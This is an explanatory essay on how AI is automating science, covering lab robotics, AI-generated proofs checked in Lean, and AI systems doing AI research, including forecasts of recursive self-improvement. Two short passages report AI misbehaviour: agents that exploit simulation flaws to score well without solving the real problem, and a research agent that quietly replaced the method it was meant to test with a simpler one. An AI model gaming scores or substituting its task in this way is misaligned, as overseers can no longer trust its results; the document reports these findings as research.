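The best reply to the long-tail argument is that the effort needed to set up a robot isn't fixed. Much of it goes into writing code, adjusting volumes and working out why the first attempts failed, and AI can already do some of this. If AI cut the 200 hours in the earlier example to 20, automation would make up for the setup time after ten runs instead of 100, and many more protocols would be worth automating.

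Carroll accepts this. He expects AI to help automate many protocols faster, starting with the most valuable. But he doubts that most protocols will be automated until robots can do skilled manual work in general, including plumbing and electrical repairs. His prediction would be wrong if robots took over most rare laboratory procedures while people still did the plumbing.

Setting up a protocol can also require new physical parts. An LLM can write a robot's instructions in minutes, but if the robot has no tool for cracking a coconut, someone has to build one. AI will therefore help most with new combinations of steps that a laboratory's machines can already perform. Combinations of steps for handling liquids in standard plates could cover a great deal of biology, but they cover much less of the work done on whole plants and animals.

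Cheaper automation may also change which questions biologists ask. Carroll has noticed that funders and executives find it easier to support projects that produce large datasets than those that rely on rare, fiddly procedures. Robots make the large projects cheaper still, which could draw money away from the small ones even though the robots don't replace the work involved in them. Carroll cites the early research behind CRISPR and mRNA vaccines as examples of what dedicated researchers can achieve on a small scale.

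## Finding proofs and checking them by computer

In mathematics, a proof takes the place of an experiment, and a computer can check it. Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, so a cascade of automation from one research stage to the next should be able to go further in mathematics than in biology.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) divides mathematical research into six stages: discovery (spotting patterns and proposing conjectures), problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. Computers could verify proofs long before they could find interesting ones, and automatic verification then helped AI developers automate problem solving. By late 2026, AI systems were producing proofs faster than mathematicians could understand them.

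### What Lean checks

In a formal proof, every step follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, and the whole proof is in a language that a computer can read. Most of the recent AI results use a language called Lean. This is a complete Lean proof that 4 is even:

```
theorem four_is_even : ∃ k : Nat, 4 = 2 * k :=
  ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

The first line states that there is a whole number k for which 4 = 2 × k. The second line gives 2 as the value of k, and "rfl" makes Lean work out both sides and check that they are equal. If the second line had 3 instead of 2, Lean would reject the proof.

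A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, and that versions of the kernel now exist in several programming languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, so mathematicians can check a proof with more than one. Proofs can also build on Mathlib, a shared library that covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a good deal of graduate mathematics.

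Translating a proof into Lean used to take a team of people. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof of his, and a group of volunteers did so. Terence Tao later recruited volunteers to formalise a proof he had written with three colleagues. By August 2026, about five years after Scholze's request, an OpenAI model could translate its own proofs of ten research results into Lean.

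Automatic checking also helps train AI systems to find proofs, because developers need to know which of a system's millions of attempts are correct. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," Tao said in June 2025 (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*). Lean can grade them instead. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), Justin Asher describes how research groups translated large numbers of problems into Lean, had a program search for proofs, and trained it on the results. He compares this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself.

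This is unlocking by supply, but here automating a later stage helped to automate an earlier one, the reverse of the order in the usual cascade argument.

### From competition problems to open questions

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, with proofs written in Lean. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool. Former medallists hired for the purpose graded its answers, while another Google DeepMind system got the same score with official certification.

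OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the company had done "very little IMO-specific work" on the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). If he is right, this is an example of unlocking by transfer, because a general improvement in reasoning carried over to mathematics. Companies publish too little about training for outsiders to tell how much of the progress since then has depended on Lean.

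Competition problems have known solutions, but open problems may have none, and it can be hard to find out whether a problem is still open. In 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports.

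A few months later, GPT-5.2 Pro did prove several Erdős problems, though one turned out to have appeared in China's 2012 Olympiad selection test. In a study of 700 Erdős problems in February 2026, Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved only four open ones without human help. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it with a second program and revises it. Mathematicians generally regarded the Erdős problems solved around that time as easy ones that nobody had got round to solving.

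### Ten unpublished problems

*First Proof* was a fairer test because no system could look up the answers. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions that had come up in their own research and kept the solutions encrypted for a week while people ran AI systems on the questions. They have since organised two more rounds.

| Round | Problems solved, out of ten |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Aletheia 6, OpenAI's internal model about 5 |
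| March–June 2026 | ProofCouncil 6, GPT-5.5 Pro 4 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3, Humanize 0 |

The rounds aren't directly comparable. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers didn't grade the first round, so it has no official scores. Aletheia's six are the answers that a majority of assessors accepted. Expert referees graded the two later rounds, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining them because the problems and the scoring changed.

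The October results are still impressive, because each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. But the organisers had chosen questions they had already answered in no more than twelve pages. As with the question Penadés gave Co-Scientist, someone already knew there was an answer worth finding.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts covered 372 families of results. The claims include a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. OpenAI estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

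About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Problems soon appeared in other papers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised another fourteen within days. An AI checker from Liu's group later found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI papers that Liu lists, though a mistake can be anything from a slip in a formula to a broken argument.

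Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but thought some of the proofs without Lean verification would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers "AI slop", while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release had begun a new era.

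Even a correct result may be less original than it looks. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can't detect this because it only checks whether a proof is valid, not where its ideas came from.

### What mathematicians had concluded by December

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. The proof covers fluids pushed by an outside force, and Liu points out that this differs from the famous problem, which has no such force.

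Mathematicians who spoke to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct. But a month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the 166-page paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the Lean version often assumes more than the paper does, so it proves weaker intermediate results. So a step in the paper could be wrong even if its Lean counterpart is right. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

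By December the theorem looked sound, but there was more doubt about the paper meant to explain it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied. On 20 November they posted their own proof for the case without an outside force. At the time of Liu's notes that month, nobody had independently checked this proof, and the pair hadn't released its numerical part.

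On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros lie on one line, apart from a known set of "trivial" ones. Alpöge had worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. He published roughly 17 million lines of Lean and a short note, but no conventional paper.

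The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced "full confidence" in the proof the next day. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that, in the checks Sutherland recorded, all 175,187 files passed, the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written checkers accepted the result. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet.

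The evidence for another of OpenAI's claims is much weaker. On 26 October, the company announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists but didn't publish it, so other mathematicians couldn't check it.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Suppose the two-line example had allowed k to be a fraction. Lean would then accept a proof that 5 is "even", with k equal to 5/2, because the proof would be valid under that incorrect definition.

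A mistake like that is easy to see in two lines. It is much harder to find in a theorem about fluid flow that depends on hundreds of definitions, especially if the AI system that wrote the proof also wrote the definitions.

The Riemann proof avoided this problem because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Number theorists had written the statement and others had reviewed it, independently of Alpöge's proof. Checkers only had to confirm that he had proved that statement.

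Few open problems already have a statement like this, and in some fields the library lacks even the basic definitions. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, suggests that few theorems in that field have been formalised because formalising them makes them so much longer. Where something is missing, researchers can tell Lean to assume a published result. The company Axiom Math did this in late November, when it extended the Riemann proof to further functions using three outside results as axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that someone still had to check that the three axioms matched the published theorems.

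### Proofs that are too long to absorb

Thang Luong, who led the Aletheia project, told Google DeepMind, "We are moving toward a future of serious 'proof indigestion'." He expects AI to produce breakthroughs faster than people can review them, and he wants automated verification to become standard.

Automated verification would remove only part of this bottleneck. The Riemann proof passed its checks in about a day, but mathematicians also want to know why a result is true and what else the method can do. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, even though he and his colleagues thought it was correct.

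AI-generated proofs may be long partly because nobody has tidied them up. Mathematicians usually spend months on a problem, learn which steps matter, and write their papers accordingly. One of OpenAI's October papers took 49 pages to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said a few weeks later that he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

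AI can also help tidy a proof. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, and also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. They could delete freely because they could use Lean to check that the proof still worked. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already started writing an explanation for human readers, with help from three AI systems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that his 22 November version was 265 pages long and still incomplete. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted a six-page account of the central argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

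It took twelve days to get from 17 million lines to six pages, so understanding a proof may delay people less than Luong fears. But this was the most famous problem in mathematics, and many people dropped other work to study it. The other results of 2026 will have to compete for readers. Lean also can't check an explanation written in ordinary language, so that needs a separate check. Two AI-assisted accounts of the Riemann proof run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and by early December nobody had fully reviewed either.

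Short, surprising proofs do better. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified and explained its argument, and many of their colleagues considered the method new enough for a top journal.

### What a proof costs

The computing cost varies widely between problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding its ten August results at about $2,000 in total, at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model. That figure excludes the cost of preparing the manuscripts and formalising the results, and it covers only the ten successes that OpenAI chose to announce. For Navier–Stokes, ENTER.CO gives a reported figure of $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel.

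Extra computing can raise the success rate, but it is expensive. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its system, which uses many model calls, cost about $350 per problem in the second round of First Proof. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12. The system solved two more problems than the single query did, at 29 times the price. That is still very cheap compared with paying a mathematician for the months that one of these problems might take, so cost limits work on the hardest problems much more than on routine ones.

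### Choosing questions worth answering

Alpöge says that he chose the problem and guided Claude to a promising approach, which combined two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes in his announcement. He had hoped to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. Choosing the approach took special judgment, but choosing the problem did not, since mathematicians had agreed on its importance for more than a century.

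Most problems don't have that kind of agreement. In July, Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is a famous claim about when certain functions can be reversed. Liu notes that experts care mainly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. A system that works through lists of open problems may solve many variants like this without advancing the parts of mathematics that people care about most.

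AI may be starting to automate the choice of questions too. Several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of the October problems itself, because the problems were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, that wouldn't show that the model's questions are any good.

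Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, imagines a future in which machines make the discoveries and mathematicians understand them and decide what to pursue next.

### Whether other sciences can follow

Luong calls mathematics "an accelerated testbed for the rest of science". Liu similarly argues that methods for long proofs should carry over to software engineering and theoretical physics. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics supports them. AI systems went from a silver medal in a school competition to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 28 months, and Tao had said only weeks before Alpöge's announcement that the hypothesis was beyond current AI, according to Zador in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. This is a reason to doubt confident claims that AI can't do some kind of scientific reasoning.

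Luong's Google DeepMind colleagues Tomašev, Franklin and others (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that fields able to check results by computer will advance faster than others, because physical tests will stay expensive. Simulations could replace some of these tests, but AI systems are good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score well without solving the real problem.

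The second view is more convincing for laboratory science. Before AI could find difficult proofs, mathematics already had proof checkers such as Lean, which took little compute and were almost never wrong, so developers could use them millions of times in training. The A-Lab, by contrast, tested about 21 recipes a day, and its software misidentified some of the products. A chemistry model that learned only from new experiments like these would improve far more slowly than a mathematics model that learned from Lean's checks.

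However, other sciences may need less human understanding than mathematics. A drug that cures patients is valuable even if nobody knows how it works, whereas a proof that nobody understands gives mathematicians little beyond the knowledge that the theorem is true. In medicine, checking is the slow part, and a successful result can be used as soon as regulators accept it.

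## AI systems that do AI research

AI research produces AI systems, which can then do more of the research themselves. An advance at one stage can therefore improve the tool used at all the others. By contrast, a better spinning machine didn't help anyone design a loom, and a new drug doesn't make chemists much faster at finding the next one.

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them, or because the research may run short of something machines can't supply.

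AI research is done on computers and needs no laboratory bench. An experiment usually involves training a model with some change to its data, design or training method, then measuring how well it performs. This takes a great deal of computing power, which researchers call compute.

### From coding to research judgement

The best-known forecast of a cascade in AI research is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In it, AI systems first overtake the best human programmers. Then they overtake the best researchers, including at deciding what to try, and design successors far beyond human ability, all by about the end of 2027. Each step depends on an assumption:

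| Step | What AI takes over | What has to be true for research to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Writing and debugging the software for experiments | Slow coding was holding research back |
| Experiments | Planning, running and analysing training runs | There is enough compute, or AI learns more from each run |
| Research judgement | Choosing questions and dropping ideas that don't work | AI can learn judgement without an automatic score for it |
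| Better successors | Most or all of AI research | Each generation adds more research ability than it takes to offset harder problems |

Coding skills transfer to experiments, since a model that can write training code can usually also start a training run and read the results. Judgement about which projects to pursue is harder to train, because no program can grade a million such decisions the way the proof checker Lean grades proofs.

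### Much more code, somewhat more software

Coding is the research stage that AI has automated fastest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. (The Decoder puts the share at over 90%.) That rise took 16 months, whereas power looms took about 60 years to account for 95% of British cotton cloth.

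AI can write most of the code without doing most of the work, because someone still has to decide what the code should do. Anthropic also reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Line counts are a poor measure of value, though, since AI can write long programs as easily as short ones.

The extra code soon piled up awaiting human review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. As in the cotton industry, automating one stage at first created more manual work at the next. AI can also review code, but a company loses an independent check if the same model writes and reviews its code.

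Software developers in general show the same gap between activity and output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Under Amdahl's law, these figures would fit if coding were about 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast. This is only a rough guide, because it uses the highest estimate for coding and assumes that coding speed rose as much as coding activity. The data also cover software in general, and a research company may never release most of the code it writes.

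### Papers written by machines

Some systems already attempt every stage up to a finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. Given a broad topic, it proposes ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then writes code and runs experiments in a branching search, keeping the best version at each stage as the starting point for the next. Finally, it writes and reviews the paper.

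The team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

This was the first time that a paper written entirely by AI had passed such a review, but the standard was low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People didn't change the papers, but they did pick the most promising ideas and results along the way. Without that help, the system might have submitted worse papers.

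Yamada and colleagues report that newer language models produce better papers, which suggests that the system will improve without much further work on it. Their evidence comes from an automated reviewer they built. On papers newer than its training data, it predicted acceptance with a balanced accuracy of 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Human reviewers are about as consistent with one another, but neither kind of review is a precise guide to quality.

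Other attempts have failed at earlier stages. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, took four ideas through a series of AI agents, and three failed during the experiments or when the agents evaluated the results. In one, the agent was supposed to combine two methods for planning. When training ran slowly, the agent replaced the new method with a simpler, familiar one, abandoning the idea it was testing. The fourth attempt produced a paper for a conference that required AI first authors.

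Most of these systems used models from 2025 or earlier. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder test. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and further credit for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded each agent's paper.

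The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Both papers got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up when the results were poor. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

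The agents' failure to use criticism may matter more than their choice of experiments. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and rejected every draft. It made many of the same complaints as the human experts. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer able to recognise good research could be used to train better agents. They can't tell whether this reviewer has that ability, because it never saw a good paper, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts.

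Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the problem wasn't limited to one model.

Kirgis and colleagues raise a more important uncertainty, which is how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions like these. Much of the work at AI companies consists of improving a measurable result, such as the time it takes to train a model to a given standard, and agents are already good at that. If enough progress comes from such work, agents' weak judgement might not hold AI progress back for long.

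The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) similarly finds that, across the field, coding, drafting and literature searches have been fairly easy to automate, but checking results, rejecting weak directions and taking responsibility for conclusions have not.

### What the companies say about themselves

Nobody outside the leading AI companies can see how much of their research AI does, so the most direct evidence comes from the companies.

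Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year, ending in August 2026. Such a fast rise is unlikely to be just noise. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and AI's share of the work may differ from its share of the progress, because the tasks that people kept could be the ones that matter most.

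Anthropic has also tested research judgement more directly by comparing Claude's choices of next step with those of human researchers. In April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing the next step is a narrower task than choosing a project, but this is some evidence that judgement can improve too. It also seems at odds with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw in Opus 4.8. One possible explanation is that a model can choose well between two steps and still fail to notice, over several days, that the whole project is not making progress.

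OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern" (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

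The words "well-defined" and "under human direction" mean that people still choose the question. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figures measure how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

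These companies have a reason to exaggerate, since investors value AI that improves itself, but also a reason to understate, since such AI may worry regulators. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on research automation that show, among other things, how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI agents. Several of the estimates below depend on those figures.

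### When researchers run short of chips

Suppose AI gives a company ten times as many capable researchers but no more chips. The extra researchers might substitute for compute by designing better experiments, or by learning from small models what others learn from large ones. Or they might all wait for the same chips, in which case labour and compute are complements and research hardly speeds up.

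Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true. Their model of progress is

Ȧ = c · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ is how fast it improves, and c is a constant. K is compute for research and L is labour, human and artificial. F combines the two into research effort. If φ is above 1, each further percentage gain in efficiency is easier to find than the last, and if it is below 1, harder. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work.

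The condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in F. If it is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and an explosion requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, which earlier studies suggest is possible. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires φ to be greater than 1. But a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

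To estimate the elasticity, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. They got two opposite answers:

| What counts as the input | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | Labour and compute substitute easily |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Labour and experiments are strong complements |

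(The elasticity can't be negative in theory. The second estimate is indistinguishable from zero.)

Both results come from the same trend. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as happens when one input replaces another. But the largest models grew even faster than compute got cheaper, so an experiment at close to full size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for them anyway, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

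The estimates can't settle which view is right. They rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI instead used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio wouldn't change the elasticity, but the elasticity could be badly distorted if the true ratio changed over time. The second estimate is especially fragile because the assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance.

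The disagreement is mainly about whether results from small experiments hold for large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that AI might get better at it. Nobody has published enough data to show how often the extrapolation fails. Companies could find out by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute, though Cunningham and colleagues accept that this would be expensive.

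AI systems that do research also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share was probably tiny at first, but if it keeps growing, agents and experiments will compete for the same chips.

Better algorithms may also need more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If future improvements do the same, a company that stopped buying chips would soon get little out of new algorithms. But companies may have found methods that suit large runs simply because they were planning large runs, in which case a shortage of chips would push them towards other methods.

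Training time is another limit, because a large training run can take three months or more and a model can't help design its successor until it is trained. Companies can shorten the wait by continuing to improve a finished model in the meantime, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much they can improve it.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A feedback loop can speed up progress and still die out. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if better AI alone is enough to keep progress speeding up, with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model this happens when

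return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures AI capability by combining many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. One estimate from past data is that doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points. Another is that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, based on both having roughly tripled each year.

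The remaining term is how much each point adds to research effort. The loop sustains itself if each point adds at least 15%. Doubling efficiency would then add 4.5 points, which would roughly double research effort, and the extra effort would double efficiency again.

The best available estimate is that each one-point rise in a model's score makes staff about 9% more productive. Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that seemed to offer little or no benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency leads to a further rise of about 50%, then 25%, and the feedback loop dies out, but it still produces much more progress than the first doubling alone.

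This result is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates differ widely. Repeating the calculation with other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and still assuming that research effort triples each year, gives:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
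|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The tenfold estimate covers all the methods used to build a model, while the threefold one covers only the first phase of training. If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point would be enough.

But 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the claimed fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and the survey behind it was about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. A broader survey of technical workers by the evaluation group METR found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point. Research effort also includes compute, so it rises by a smaller proportion than researchers' productivity. If researchers account for a third of research effort, as one estimate of training costs suggests, even a fourfold gain in their productivity adds only about 3% per point. The loop therefore probably doesn't sustain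 itself yet.

The figure is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same work that the newest systems are "likely approaching" the threshold. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who know more about those systems than outsiders do but also have a stake in the answer.

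Chan and colleagues also consider what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. They cite estimates that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use 1. At exactly 1, fully automated research would continue at a steady pace. If the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This projection assumes there is no compute bottleneck, but Whitfill and Wu couldn't rule one out.

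Until AI can do every task, the kind of improvement also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let the same chips do more AI work from improvements that let AI do tasks only people could do before. If tasks are as complementary as Benjamin Jones assumes and AI labour is already abundant, adding more of it would increase research output by almost nothing, while halving the share of tasks that only people can do would quadruple it. Raising the share of work that Anthropic's AI does with little supervision from 26% to 90% would therefore be far more valuable than making the same 26% ten times cheaper. This model also leaves out shortages of compute.

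AI may help with some parts of building a model much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary growth spurts. If training involves two processes that use the same amount of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Rapid progress for a few months therefore wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun.

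In a slower feedback loop, better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly happening already, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition also helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI were already making AI research much faster, models should eventually improve faster too. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, claims that progress is getting much faster. But Anthropic's own assessment found no sustained twofold acceleration, and the writer Ramez Naam reviewed the public data in September 2026 and saw flat results on a set of OpenAI's real research tasks.

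These accounts may be compatible. AI could make many tasks several times faster while the whole process gains much less, as in the ten-stage project. Some of the gains may also have offset harder problems, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. It's impossible to tell from the data whether this happened or AI had little effect, because nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without AI.

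Results on individual research tasks have improved quickly. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. But reproducing results is a well-defined task with a known answer, so it counts as the kind of engineering that agents already do well.

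Forecasters have disagreed about what comes next. In August 2025, METR asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark put the chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. His estimate is for a different event, which could happen without progress speeding up sharply if the successor were only slightly better.

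Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the time the company announced its research intern. He thinks faster progress is creating new dangers. If companies or governments agreed with him, the pace of progress would depend partly on how long people took to check each model before using it to build the next.

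Even if AI research began to accelerate itself, other sciences might not speed up. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term gains are most likely in work that a computer can score quickly, such as software and mathematics. AI agents can change a training program, measure the result and learn from it within hours. A system that improved itself this way could become extremely good at training AI models without learning much about how a drug affects patients, because its experiments wouldn't provide that information.

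## Backlogs, checking and publication across the sciences

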